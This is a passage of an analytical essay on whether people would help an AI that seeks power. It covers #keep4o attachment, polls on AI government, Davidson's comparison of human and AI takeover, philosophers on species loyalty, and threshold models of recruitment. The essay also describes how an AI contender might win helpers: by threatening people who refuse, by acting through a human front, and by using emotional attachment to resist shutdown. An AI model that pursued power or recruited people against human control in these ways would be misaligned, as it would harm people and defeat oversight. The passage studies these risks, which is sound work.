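They were also defending a model that OpenAI had come to see as less safe. The company had withdrawn one update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much, and presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. Wu recounts that a member of OpenAI's staff publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment a safety problem. An AI contender would benefit from supporters who opposed switching it off, even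 if they did not know it was seeking power.

Still, the #keep4o campaign was mostly a dispute between customers and a company. Its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of a "calculated breach of trust". Lai found that posts about OpenAI taking away users' choice were more likely to use the language of rights, and one user asked others not to hate GPT-5, because "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy." Users who wanted OpenAI to keep offering GPT-4o did not necessarily want the model to govern them.

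*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users did more than complain and were making their own substitutes before the model disappeared. When an earlier companion app called Soulmate shut down, some of its users tried to "reincarnate" their companions on other services. These efforts come closer to helping an AI survive against its makers' wishes, although the copies were imitations that the users controlled. Kulveit also claims that some characters GPT-4o adopted in conversation persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. He doesn't say how many people did so, but he expects later systems to be more persuasive.

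Violence on behalf of an AI is very rare. In April 2025, police in Florida shot dead a man who had charged at them with a knife. He had a history of serious mental illness and had fallen in love with an AI character called Juliet. He believed OpenAI had killed her and had talked of taking revenge on the company's executives. He wanted to avenge an AI rather than help one gain power, and because of his illness, his case is weak evidence of what other users attached to an AI would do.

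Attachment itself is much more common. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, based on surveys of more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, 11% said they would consider a romantic relationship with an AI. People occasionally betray their countries for human lovers, but most people in love are never asked to. Nobody has tested whether someone who loves a chatbot would harm other people for it.

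### People who would rather have an AI in charge

Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* reports a survey of 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39, conducted in autumn 2025. It found that 41% supported taking power away from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control most public policy decisions, while 49% opposed it. Fewer would let an AI determine what rights people have (36%) or control the world's largest militaries (35%). Support for the policy proposal was higher among men (46%) than women (37%).

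The wording of the questions, given in full in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), encouraged people to say yes. Before asking about lawmakers, the pollsters pointed out that many Americans were unhappy with their officials and politicians. Before asking about militaries, they mentioned the war in Ukraine and said the purpose of AI control was to reduce deaths in war. They didn't mention any risks, or say who would build the AI or whether anyone could remove it. People who answered yes to the military question may mainly have wanted fewer deaths.

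The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the survey, and the published questions also credit the website StoppingSocialism.com. Heartland's Donald Kendal called the results stunning and interpreted them as a sign of an "AI strong man mentality" among the young. An organisation that wants to raise the alarm about young people's politics has little reason to word its questions cautiously. Supporters were also less committed than opponents, since 20% of respondents strongly supported giving an AI control of policy and 34% strongly opposed it.

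Independent surveys suggest much less enthusiasm. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues surveyed 5,023 US adults for Pew in June 2025 (*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025). According to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025), 60% of them opposed AI having any role in decisions about how to govern the country. That sample included older people, who may be warier of AI, but young Americans don't seem especially keen on it either. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) found mistrust of AI among 18- to 34-year-olds, 27% of whom believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to it. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had cooled towards AI, especially young adults.

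People can distrust both human institutions and AI, although Heartland's explanation was that young people will turn to AI because they have lost faith in human institutions. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), 1,198 people each considered examples of government decisions on tax, welfare and bail. Their trust in government averaged only 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, yet 49% of answers favoured less AI in government and 19% favoured more. Some of the examples described drawbacks of using AI, which may have put people off. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, American voters found political information from candidates more trustworthy than information from AI, by 36% to 14%.

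The most informative surveys come from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public input into AI, because it asked both whether AI would decide better and whether people wanted it to decide. Its 2025 index reports that 58% of people trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) gives the same 58% for a stronger claim, that AI could make better decisions for people than local representatives. That looks like a mix-up, since Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, puts the share who believed this about their government representatives at 37%.

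In 2026 the figure was almost the same, at 36.6%. But when the Collective Intelligence Project asked people how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% chose to have an AI decide for them. About half wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they decided for themselves. So perhaps one in ten of the people who thought an AI would govern better wanted it to, although the two questions differed and the second was about local matters. And 65.8% said AI should never set the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans. The sample of 1,103 people wasn't nationally representative, but it was young and comfortable with technology, so it probably contained a larger share of supporters of AI rule than the general public does.

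Only 8.4% wanted a human to decide for them, which suggests that many people who rejected the AI wanted to keep their own say rather than be ruled by a human. A common reason they gave was that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected. People with that view might resist a human dictator just as firmly.

The project's most relevant question for an AI contender was whether an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated that the outcome would be better. In 2025, 28% agreed that it should. Some of them may have been thinking of an AI coup, and others of a self-driving car that crosses a solid line to avoid a child.

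### When people can vote for an AI

Actual elections suggest less support for AI politicians than polls do. In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, a man stood for mayor in 2018 as the representative of an AI and came third with about 4,000 votes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that the "AI mayor" received only 516 votes in 2022. The ballot was secret, so voters didn't have to fear their neighbours' contempt for choosing an AI. They may have thought the candidate couldn't win, but that would also be a reason to expect few people to side with an AI early on.

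Support for AI in politics is higher when the AI would share power. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* cites a 2024 study in which over 60% of people would approve of giving an AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. NBC Washington reported a 2021 poll by IE University in which 51% of Europeans and 75% of respondents in China favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an AI, while 60% of Americans were opposed. The poll predates ChatGPT, so the answers probably reflected people's opinion of politicians more than experience of capable AI.

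Most of these proposals would give an AI power lawfully, so supporting them isn't siding with an AI against other humans. A voter who wants an AI to set tax rates might be appalled if it seized the treasury. But people who support AI rule have already dropped one objection to joining an AI contender, that a ruler should be human. They would still have to decide whether it matters how the AI came to power.

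### If the alternative is a human dictator

A person who would never choose an AI over an elected government might still choose one over a tyrant. Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, published by Forethought, compares an AI that seizes the world with a human who uses AI to do the same. Davidson argues that AI systems will probably have better values than people on average, because evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, while AI developers try to reward honesty and kindness. Developers can also watch an AI's behaviour far more closely than anyone can watch a child's.

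But only some people and some AIs would seize power, and they are likely to be worse than average. Davidson recognizes that this could count more heavily against AI, because nobody knows much about what future systems will value. As a made-up example, suppose we score values from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), and that humans are spread evenly between 20 and 60 and AIs between 0 and 100. The average AI would score 50 and the average human 40. But if only those below 30 would seize power, the AIs that did so would average 15 and the humans 25.

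Davidson doubts that bad values are the main reason an AI would take over. An AI might seize power because its training had failed to make it obedient, and still care about human welfare. A human who seized the world would probably be unusually ruthless, and might be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks an AI is less likely to be. He also expects an AI clever enough to take over to make fewer disastrous mistakes. But he worries that future systems will spend most of their training on finishing tasks in simulated workplaces, which rewards productivity more than kindness. On balance, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

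Davidson also posted the essay *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, where readers disputed its view of both AI takeover and human takeover. One reader said that AI systems often learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended, and saw no reason to expect that humans would even recognise those goals. This reader also thought an AI much more likely to cause human extinction, because almost no competent human wants that. Another answered that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, so a dictator who could replace everyone with machines might not bother to keep the rest of humanity alive.

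The first reader replied that people mostly want things from other people, even if all they want is to be feared, and that machines wouldn't satisfy them. The second expected AIs to be funnier, braver and better company than humans. The disagreement matters because people who survive under a tyranny may one day overthrow it, while extinction is permanent. This seems a strong reason to prefer the human dictator when nothing is known about either contender. It would be weaker if people knew the human was planning a genocide and the AI had so far treated people well.

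Davidson compares outcomes without urging anyone to help either side, but his argument could appeal to people with no affection for AI and no wish to see humanity replaced, much as some Soviet citizens saw Germany as a lesser evil than Stalin. One reader who replied had worried about the dangers of AI for years, and admitted to muttering "Claude for President" when frustrated with the government. The reader imagined a guardian with a fixed term, after which humanity could choose another AI or govern itself again. When the reader put the idea to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, it answered that it would work to hand power back, but an AI that meant to keep power could give the same answer.

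## Is loyalty to one's species a good reason or a prejudice?

When Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist, he was treating loyalty to humanity as a prejudice like racism. Many people have come to see their reluctance to work under a woman or live beside a foreigner as a prejudice, and have given it up or at least grown ashamed of it. If they came to see their loyalty to other humans the same way, it might no longer keep them from siding with an AI.

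Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because it belongs to another species. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous in the 1970s when he used it to attack how people treat animals. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, he describes it as a bias similar in important respects to those behind racism and sexism.

The best-known philosophical defence of putting humans first is *The Human Prejudice* (Williams, 2006), a lecture Bernard Williams gave towards the end of his life. He argues that people can favour humans simply because they are human, and that this attitude works differently from racism and sexism.

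### Important to whom?

Williams starts with the old idea that humans matter to the universe. Some Renaissance writers praised man as the most perfect of creatures, while Luther thought him wretched and fallen, but they agreed that the human condition was a central concern of God. Even Bertrand Russell, who dwelt on how tiny the earth is in the pitiless expanse around it, seems to have felt that humans had taken a cosmic test and scored almost nothing. Williams thinks there is no such test. If the universe has no point of view, humans can't be important or unimportant to it. They are important from the human point of view, which is the one we have.

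A person who puts humans first may only mean that humans are more important to us, just as a mother can put her daughter first without believing that her daughter is objectively more important than other children. This answers critics who say that anyone who puts humans first must believe that humans are objectively more important.

### "It's a human being"

Critics also say that a preference needs a reason, and that "she's one of us" is the kind of reason a racist gives. Williams replies that few racists or sexists have thought "he's black" or "she's a woman" was reason enough. At first they discriminated without giving a reason. When somebody demanded one, they claimed that black people or women were weaker in intellect or character, which at least sounded relevant to who should vote or get a job. These claims were false, and they survived because they helped to keep the system of discrimination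 going.

People who favour humans rarely do so because humans have languages, literatures and technologies that no other animal has. If we hear that human beings can't get out of a burning building, we send help without asking what else is true of them. Williams doubts that human achievements could justify the preference anyway. Insects are also astonishing, and the judgement that culture matters more than the variety of beetles is a human judgement.

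Williams admits that none of this proves that favouring humans isn't a prejudice. A critic could answer that the prejudice is so deep that people can't even produce bad reasons for it. But he points out another difference between favouring humans and racism. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because black people have their own views about how to live together. Other animals can't ask for or offer a justification, so the only question is how humans should treat them. An AI can do both, so this part of Williams's defence wouldn't justify refusing to listen to one.

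Singer would replace "it's a human being" with properties such as self-awareness and rationality, often grouped together as personhood, and ask whether each individual has them. Williams asks why those properties count as reasons when being human doesn't. If they count because we value them, then being human should count too, since we also value human beings. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, the argument relies on the cosmic test again.

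Singer's deeper answer is that suffering matters, no matter who suffers. Many utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on everyone's welfare, imagine an ideal observer who takes on all the suffering in the world equally. Williams thinks they haven't considered what this would be like. He says that anyone who took it all on, even for a few seconds, would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet.

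Singer and the philosopher Julian Savulescu objected that a sensible utilitarian's observer would also count happiness. Grau (2016) defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answering that a decent person who felt all that suffering would get little consolation from feeling the pleasures too. Even if that is true, it is a weak argument against impartiality. A health minister can compare the deaths that two epidemics would cause without feeling each one, and feeling them would probably make her judgment worse.

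### Three kinds of alien

After discussing humans and animals, Williams supposes that intelligent aliens arrive with advanced technology, rules of their own and some ability to communicate with us.

In the simplest case the aliens are hostile and want to destroy us, as in *Independence Day*, or to eat us. Robert Nozick once argued that if people claim a right to eat less intelligent animals, they must grant much cleverer visitors a right to eat people. Williams thinks it would be crazy to debate the visitors' rights at all. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who wrote that he defended himself against a tiger, not his right. Knowing what to do would be almost as easy if the aliens had come to help us in ways we recognised as help.

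Williams then imagines that the aliens are benevolent but very disgusting. What may be their faces seethe with what look like worms, and they want to live closely with us. A philosopher might point out that their kindness is morally significant, unlike their looks. But Williams asks what we should do if their peaceful aim is to make the world more disgusting by our standards, and if nobody can ever get used to them. He doesn't answer, but the case suggests that people could have grounds for refusing to share a life with someone who has done nothing wrong.

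The aliens in the last case are fairly good-looking, extremely benevolent and reasonable. They have much more experience than we do of running peaceful societies, and they have learned that asserting one's own species too much, or having too much cultural independence, leads to instability and destruction. So they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and, as far as necessary, of some of our cultural peculiarities. Of the three, they are the most like an AI that people might want in charge. They offer peace and competence, and they would decide which parts of human life to remove.

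### Collaborators and resisters

Williams expects humans to disagree about whether to accept the managers' rule. He calls those who would accept it collaborators and those who would oppose it resisters, and guesses that the utilitarians will collaborate. The resisters organise under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams compares them to a people, such as the Basques, defending its culture against a group that wants to dominate or absorb it. Being Basque isn't an ethical idea in itself, but loyalty to one's own people is. Basque separatists appeal to that loyalty, and the resisters similarly appeal to loyalty to their species.

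His main claim is that we already have this ethical concept. We use it whenever we give someone special consideration because they are human, which is why we don't first check each person for rationality or self-awareness. We rarely have to state it, because no other creature on earth can appeal to loyalty to a different species.

Williams accepts that loyalty to one's species is open to criticism. He notes that many people approve of group loyalty in subordinate groups but dislike it in dominant ones. He also notes that such loyalty often comes with lies about differences between groups, coercive rhetoric and violence. And he thinks opponents of speciesism quite often have a point about particular policies towards animals.

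### How the argument reaches its last question

The collaborators have to persuade other humans, so they need arguments that humans can follow. Williams supposes that the aliens accept these arguments too, because they rest on principles any rational being could share. Those principles might support only a non-aggression pact under which the two species keep apart. But if humans and aliens are to live together, the shared principles may not protect human peculiarities, or even require the aliens to tolerate them. If the aliens are right that human prejudices cause injustice, anyone who judges only by the shared principles should help to eliminate those prejudices.

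Williams then supposes that the aliens study our history and conclude, fairly and with regret, that humans can't be reformed and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. He doesn't say that wise aliens would think this, or that the collaborators would have to agree. But a collaborator who hesitated couldn't rule out that the hesitation was one more self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

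This is a powerful challenge to someone who thinks that only the total of happiness and suffering matters, but a weaker one to people who believe in universal rights. They can say that killing innocent people is wrong whatever their species, and oppose the aliens without any special loyalty to humans. That rule is hardly self-serving, since it would protect the aliens just as well. Similarly, someone who believes that every people should govern itself can object on those grounds to the milder plan to remove our prejudices. The survey respondents who said that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected may have been reasoning this way.

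### Singer picks a side

In a 2009 reply that Grau quotes, Singer urged people to reject the tribal instinct and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could ever find no alternative to removing our species, but he would accept our removal if that really were the case.

Singer gave the same answer in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen (Conversations with Tyler, 2023). Cowen said he knew of no utilitarian who would sign up to fight with the aliens, and Singer replied that Cowen had just met one. When Cowen accused him of selling out his fellow humans, Singer said he had no particular loyalty to his species over the general good, and that with everything at stake this was not like supporting a football team.

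His support was conditional. He first assumed that the aliens were wiser than us, that they gave full weight to human interests and that their calculations were right. Cowen replied that they might not be wise, only happier than us and better at running the earth. Singer still sided with them, provided their rule would produce more happiness overall, not just more for themselves. When Cowen asked what he would do if there were no common measure of human and alien happiness, Singer said he wouldn't know. He also said that people who can't be confident in their calculations should often follow ordinary rules instead, and cited Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur, as someone who had trusted his own judgement too much.

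For anyone deciding whether to side with a real contender, these conditions matter more than Singer's willingness to change sides. The contender would probably supply the calculations, and it would have every reason to conclude that the world would be better off under its rule. An AI that was good at arguing could get a lot of help from careless followers of Singer, though careful ones might never be confident enough to join it.

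### Is species membership arbitrary?

Savulescu attacked Williams in a chapter subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?", about what humans would owe to greatly enhanced successors. He pointed out that racists could treat race as Williams treats humanity, as a basic reason that needs no support. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, not how they might work. This reading of Williams is fair, but Savulescu's point still limits what the comparison can show. If a racist who stopped offering excuses and just said "he's white" would be no better for it, then a person who says "she's human" deserves no credit for offering none.

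Savulescu also argues that species membership is morally arbitrary, because it comes down to who can interbreed or what their chromosomes look like. If we discovered that half the people around us were made of silicon rather than carbon, we probably wouldn't mind much, which he takes to show that species doesn't matter to us. Grau thinks that what matters to people is instead the everyday idea of a human being, which is much older than genetics, and that we would still count our silicon neighbours as human. Patrone (*In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'*, 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu and, according to Grau, agrees that Williams didn't have a purely biological idea in mind.

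In Grau's reply, the loyalty doesn't depend on chromosomes, but this also makes it easier to change who counts as human. If silicon neighbours count as human because they have always lived as humans do, then a machine that had shared people's lives for long enough might begin to count too.

Savulescu later looked for a more modest loyalty he could accept. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) change the occupants of Williams's burning building. If one room holds a permanently unconscious human and the other holds a benevolent alien with all the capacities of a person, they think a rescuer must save the alien. If both occupants are persons, they think it plausible that the rescuer may choose the human. They suggest this is because humans share, only with one another, the biological and cultural history in which they developed the abilities that make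 them persons.

The three philosophers describe this partiality as very weak and concede that it may turn out to be ordinary speciesism. It applies only after people have met their stricter duties to persons of any kind. In a conflict, it would work as a tie-breaker. Someone choosing between a human contender and an AI that would rule equally well might reasonably choose the human, but this partiality would give them little reason to prefer a cruel human ruler to a kind AI.

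Other philosophers doubt that many people are loyal to their species. In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) thinks Singer failed to show that speciesism is a mere prejudice, but also that most of us aren't speciesists. He believes most people hold a view he calls modal personism, which gives special weight to beings that are persons or could have been persons. Roger Wertheimer argues in *Slandering Speciesism* that people have always thought being human was sufficient for full moral status, but never that it was necessary. They can imagine aliens, like those in the *Star Wars* cantina, whom they would recognise as moral equals.

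If Kagan and Wertheimer are right, people might grant an AI the same moral status as a human once they believed it was a person. That wouldn't commit them to siding with it, since soldiers regularly fight people they regard as their moral equals.

### Helping and harming

Jeff McMahan, a philosopher who wrote his doctorate under Williams, was already a vegetarian when they met. For years he assumed that Williams must have good arguments for eating meat, until he read the lecture. In his memoir *Bernard Williams*, he calls it a profound disappointment. He makes two objections to it.

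McMahan argues that special relationships give us stronger reasons to help people but make little difference to our reasons not to harm them. A father should do more to save his own child than to save a stranger's, but his reason not to kill the stranger's child is about as strong as his reason not to kill his own. McMahan also thinks Williams never asked how important a relationship shared species is. He puts the tie between parent and child at one end of the scale and shared species at the other, beside shared race.

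This reply partly misses Williams's argument, since his lecture contains no real defence of eating meat. But the difference between helping and harming is useful for thinking about sides. Siding with an AI against other humans means helping to harm them, and by McMahan's reasoning most of what is wrong with that has nothing to do with loyalty. It would be just as wrong for a visiting alien to help enslave us. So someone could reject speciesism completely and still have a very strong reason to refuse an AI's offer. By the same reasoning, loyalty to humans would not justify cruelty to an AI that could suffer.

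In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) defends moral individualism, the view that how we should treat a being depends on its own characteristics rather than on its group. He rejects several arguments that belonging to the human species, or sharing a human way of life, gives someone a higher moral status than any animal.

### Why we don't eat our dead

The philosopher Cora Diamond thinks that individualists have misunderstood what being human means to people. In a 1978 essay on eating meat, she pointed out that we don't eat our dead, even when someone has died in an accident and the flesh would be good to eat. A corpse isn't rational or self-aware and can't suffer, so its capacities can't explain why we don't eat it. Diamond, a vegetarian herself, argued that we understand a human being as, in part, something that is not to be eaten. People learn this, along with giving each other names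 and funerals, before they learn any theory of rights.

Grau uses her example against Savulescu, who had argued that people's willingness to let doctors disconnect the feeding tubes of patients with severe brain damage shows that they really care about personhood. Grau answers that if our practices show what we value, we have to look at all of them, and many show that we value human beings in ways that no list of capacities captures. McMahan accepts that individualists would find it hard to justify our treatment of the dead, but he asks whether this counts against their theory or against the practice.

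Diamond has also defended Williams's lecture, which she thinks critics including Singer and McMahan misunderstood. She connects it with his lifelong doubts about moral theories. Grau traces much of the dispute to a difference in temperament. Singer, Savulescu and McMahan are willing to follow an argument to a conclusion that most people find appalling, while Williams and Diamond take such a conclusion as a sign of an earlier mistake in the argument.

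Diamond's examples suggest that loyalty to humans might be hard to argue away, since people acquire it long before they hear any argument for or against it. But a long-standing practice can still be bad, and people once learned to look down on other castes just as early in life.

### Intelligible or justified?

Williams concludes only that the idea of loyalty to one's species is "entirely coherent", and allows that people may argue about its merits. An idea can be coherent without being a good guide to action. Loyalty to a clan, for example, is coherent, but it has led people to hide murderers.

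Williams doesn't offer much more because of his general view of reasons. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from what already motivates them, could lead them to do it. As Grau explains, these motivations include loyalties, emotional reactions and commitments as well as desires, and all of them can change as the person thinks. Someone who cares about humanity can therefore have a reason to resist the aliens even if humanity has no cosmic importance. But if someone doesn't care about humanity, and wouldn't after thinking carefully, Williams can't say that they are overlooking a reason to resist. He could ask Faggella's guests which side they were on, but he couldn't prove that they had chosen wrongly.

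Williams shows that loyalty to humanity is intelligible, and that people needn't give it up merely because someone calls it a prejudice. But he doesn't establish how much it should count against peace, justice or the lives of one's own family, so his argument is more likely to reassure people who already feel this loyalty than to create it in others.

### Joining on principle and joining to survive

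When Williams asks whether opponents of speciesism would want us to join the managers, he means joining "on principle". He sets aside people who would join because they couldn't win, which he says might be sensible if not very heroic. The two kinds of collaborator could do the same work, but they would leave for different reasons. If the AI began to lose, the one who joined to survive would look for a way out, while the principled one would have no new reason to leave. If the AI turned out to be unjust but was still winning, the principled one should leave and the other might stay.

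People who side with an AI on principle and people who join it to survive would also react differently to philosophy. A principled collaborator might change sides after reading Williams, or after noticing that the AI didn't meet Singer's conditions. Someone who joined to survive may already agree with Williams and feel like a traitor, as Kuran's model of private discomfort would suggest. Convincing them that species loyalty is a prejudice might make joining less painful, but it wouldn't be their reason for joining.

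In practice the two motives would often mix. People don't like to think of themselves as cowards or opportunists, and accusing the resisters of speciesism would let them see themselves more favorably. Williams describes how racists defended themselves with arguments that seemed to be about the matter in hand, and that lasted because they served people with power. If many officials accepted the moral case against speciesism just as an AI started winning, there would be good reason to suspect their motives, though the case itself might still be sound.

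Joining an AI because defeat looks certain isn't always selfish. A mayor might cooperate with an AI to stop it from cutting off the town's water. Williams's phrase suits her well enough if she keeps the pumps running, but it would be too kind if she also helped the AI hunt down resisters in the next town.

### If humans made the contender

Williams was writing about visitors from space. Applying his argument to an AI that humans built and trained on their own writing extends it, and some parts of the argument fit this case better than others.

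His basic point applies easily to an AI, since it isn't a member of our species. People who resisted it could appeal to loyalty to humanity, just as they could against the aliens. They wouldn't need to show that humans are cleverer or kinder than the AI, which they might not be able to do.

Pugh and colleagues' appeal to shared history is harder to apply to AI than to their aliens, who had no part in that history. An AI had no part in our evolution or in most of our past either, but it learned from what people wrote about them, and it may know more about human history than any human does. Someone might feel closer to an AI than to an alien for that reason, as the researcher who thought something of the human spirit would live on in AI evidently did. But learning about a history is different from living through it, just as a foreign scholar may know more about the Basques than most Basques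 do without being Basque.

Humans may also owe something to what they make. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that if an AI were like humans in every morally relevant respect, our duties to it would not be appreciably weaker because it was nonhuman or because we had made it. They think making it would probably give us extra duties. If so, resisters would have to take an AI's complaints more seriously than those of uninvited aliens. Even then, they wouldn't owe it power over other people, just as parents don't owe their children help in wronging others.

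The biggest difference is how independent the verdict on humanity would be. Williams's managers judge us from outside, after long experience of other societies, which is part of why their judgement deserves respect. An AI that learned from human writing would have absorbed centuries of complaints about humanity, from sermons on sin to essays on factory farming. Its case against us could be very persuasive, partly because humans wrote so much of it. It could also have picked up our prejudices, including those the managers were supposed to cure. A collaborator impressed that even a machine had such a low opinion of humanity might be hearing human opinions repeated.

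## How much difference would a higher barrier make?

Suppose people do find an AI harder to join than a human faction. Whether this would stop the AI depends on what else they consider and on what the people around them do. The next few paragraphs use arithmetic to show how these factors combine, with invented numbers because nobody has measured the real ones.

### One person's decision

Let G be what a person gains from having joined a contender that wins, L the punishment for having joined one that loses, and I the identity cost, which the person pays whoever wins. Refusing to join counts as zero. If the person thinks the contender's chance of victory is p, joining is worth pG − (1 − p)L − I. This reaches zero, and the person joins, when

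p = (L + I) / (G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 5, someone with no identity cost joins when victory looks 33% likely. The table shows how the threshold changes.

| Situation | G | L | I | Chance of victory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identity cost | 10 | 5 | 0 | 33% |
| Some identity cost | 10 | 5 | 3 | 53% |
| Identity cost as large as the gain | 10 | 5 | 10 | 100% |
| The AI is only 50% likely to keep its promise | 5 | 5 | 3 | 80% |
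| The AI threatens people who refuse | 20 | 5 | 3 | 32% |
| The human side punishes defectors more harshly | 10 | 15 | 3 | 72% |

If I is greater than G, nobody joins at any odds, because even certain victory wouldn't make up for the identity cost.

An identity cost raises the threshold more when the person distrusts the AI. If the AI is only 50% likely to keep its promise, and a broken promise leaves the person no better off than someone who refused, the expected gain falls to 5 and the threshold is 50% even with no identity cost. An identity cost of 3 adds another 30 percentage points, compared with 20 when the promise was reliable.

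Threats work in the AI's favour. If a victorious AI would inflict a loss of 10 on everyone who had refused to join it, the difference between having joined and having refused rises from 10 to 20. A person with an identity cost of 3 now joins when the AI's chance of winning reaches 32%, slightly earlier than someone with no identity cost would have joined without the threat. A person with an identity cost of 10, who would have waited for certainty, joins at 60%.

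The human side can respond by punishing defectors, which raises L, but this deters people less as its defeat looks likelier.

A fixed identity cost matters less when the stakes are larger. If G and L were ten times as large and I were still 3, the identity cost would raise the threshold only from 33% to 35%. If the identity cost also grew tenfold, the threshold would be back at 53%.

Joining a human enemy also has an identity cost. If that cost were 2 for a hated human faction and 3 for an AI, the thresholds would be 47% and 53%. A contender that was winning quickly might rise from the lower threshold to the higher one in a week.

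### A price or a veto?

In the formula, a large enough gain outweighs identity, but some people may refuse any offer that conflicts with theirs.

*Political Identity* (Bursztyn, Callen and colleagues, 2020) gave 1,152 young Pakistani men a personality survey, then offered them a bonus if they ticked a box thanking the funder for its generosity. The funder was either the US government or a university in Lahore. When the bonus was 100 rupees and the choice was private, 25% refused the American money and 8% refused the university's. At 500 rupees, about a day's wage for a manual worker, 10% refused the American money, not reliably more than the 6% who refused the university's. This suggests that most of the men who would have given up 100 rupees to avoid thanking the United States would have thanked it for 500.

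Americans divided over abortion were more stubborn in *Individuals prefer to harm their own group rather than help an opposing group* (Gershon and Fridman, 2022). The researchers planned to donate $10 to an organisation on each side. They asked 268 people to choose between adding $1 to their opponents' donation and taking some amount, from ten cents to $10, from their own side's. The median participant was willing to take away about $1.50 to avoid giving the opponents $1, and 28% gave up the whole $10. They made these choices even though participants generally thought their own side made better use of its money.

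That 28% might have changed their minds if refusing had cost their side $10,000. The experiment let them give up at most $10, and it wasn't their money, so we can't tell whether they would refuse at any price.

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) asked 43 participants to choose between opposite statements about themselves, which ranged from whether they preferred Coke or Pepsi to whether they would kill an innocent person. Participants could then offer to sign the opposite statement for between $1 and $100, or refuse to sell. For most answers, they either asked for $1 or refused to sell. One participant offered to sell every answer for $1, while another would sell only 8% of them. People were least willing to sell answers about the sanctity of human life, especially children's lives.

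The same person may therefore give up one value for enough money but refuse any amount for another. If people choose sides the same way, an AI would find more helpers by asking for passwords than by asking people to kill, even if the passwords led to deaths later. But signing a false statement doesn't commit anyone to anything, and someone who refuses $100 might still accept a larger sum.

Raising the offer can also make some people more determined to refuse. *What Sustains Wars*, a 2025 review of research on the will to fight, warns that attempts to buy off devoted fighters could backfire, though it accepts that cost-benefit calculation also plays a part in conflicts. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that I stays the same when G rises, but a bigger bribe may increase the identity cost for someone who finds it insulting.

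Most people would probably join an AI if offered enough, while a minority would either refuse any offer or want more than any experimenter could provide. The opponents of AI who told researchers that no benefit would change their minds could belong to that minority.

### A hundred people in a square

The formula takes the chance of victory as given, but that chance depends partly on how many people have already joined. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* illustrates this with 100 people in a square who might riot. One will riot alone, a second will riot once one person has, a third once two have, and so on up to someone who waits for 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

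If the person who was waiting for one other to riot is replaced by someone who waits for two, the first person riots and nobody follows. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the original case and a "demented troublemaker" in the second, although the two crowds differ by only one person.

Suppose these 100 people are deciding whether to join a contender, and the original thresholds are for a human faction. All of them join it. If the contender is an AI and everyone needs to see five more people join first, nobody joins. Needing just one more would have the same effect, because the chain depends on somebody being willing to go first. So nobody joining the AI wouldn't necessarily show strong loyalty to humanity.

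Some people, such as successionists, might feel no extra reluctance to side with an AI. If the ten most willing people were exempt from the extra 5, those ten would join. The next person would join a human faction once it had ten members, but would wait until the AI's side had fifteen, so recruitment would stop at ten. Five more recruits from outside would restart it, and then everyone would join. Five machines might have the same effect if people counted them as members of the AI's side.

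The barrier could also disappear as people join. Once ten people have joined an AI, siding with it may no longer seem like abandoning humanity. If the other 90 people's extra 5 disappears at that point, the next person joins and the rest follow, until all 100 have joined. If the AI acts through a human front, so that people think they are joining a human faction, the extra 5 may never apply.

These thresholds may be too neat to be realistic. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When they vary little, at most about six people join. Once their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary, passes about 12.2, the number who join jumps to nearly 100.

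The same method shows what an extra 5 would do in such a crowd. With a standard deviation of 13, practically everyone joins the human faction but only about one person joins the AI. With a standard deviation of 20, practically everyone joins either one, and with a standard deviation of 5, nobody joins either. So a modest barrier can make a huge difference, but only in a crowd that was already close to its tipping point.

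Nobody knows people's real thresholds, and a country contains many crowds. Granovetter points out that if a gathering has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, the chance that none of ten separate gatherings becomes one is only 35%. An AI could approach many companies and governments at the same time, and it might need only a few of them to side with it.

### Does the barrier wear away?

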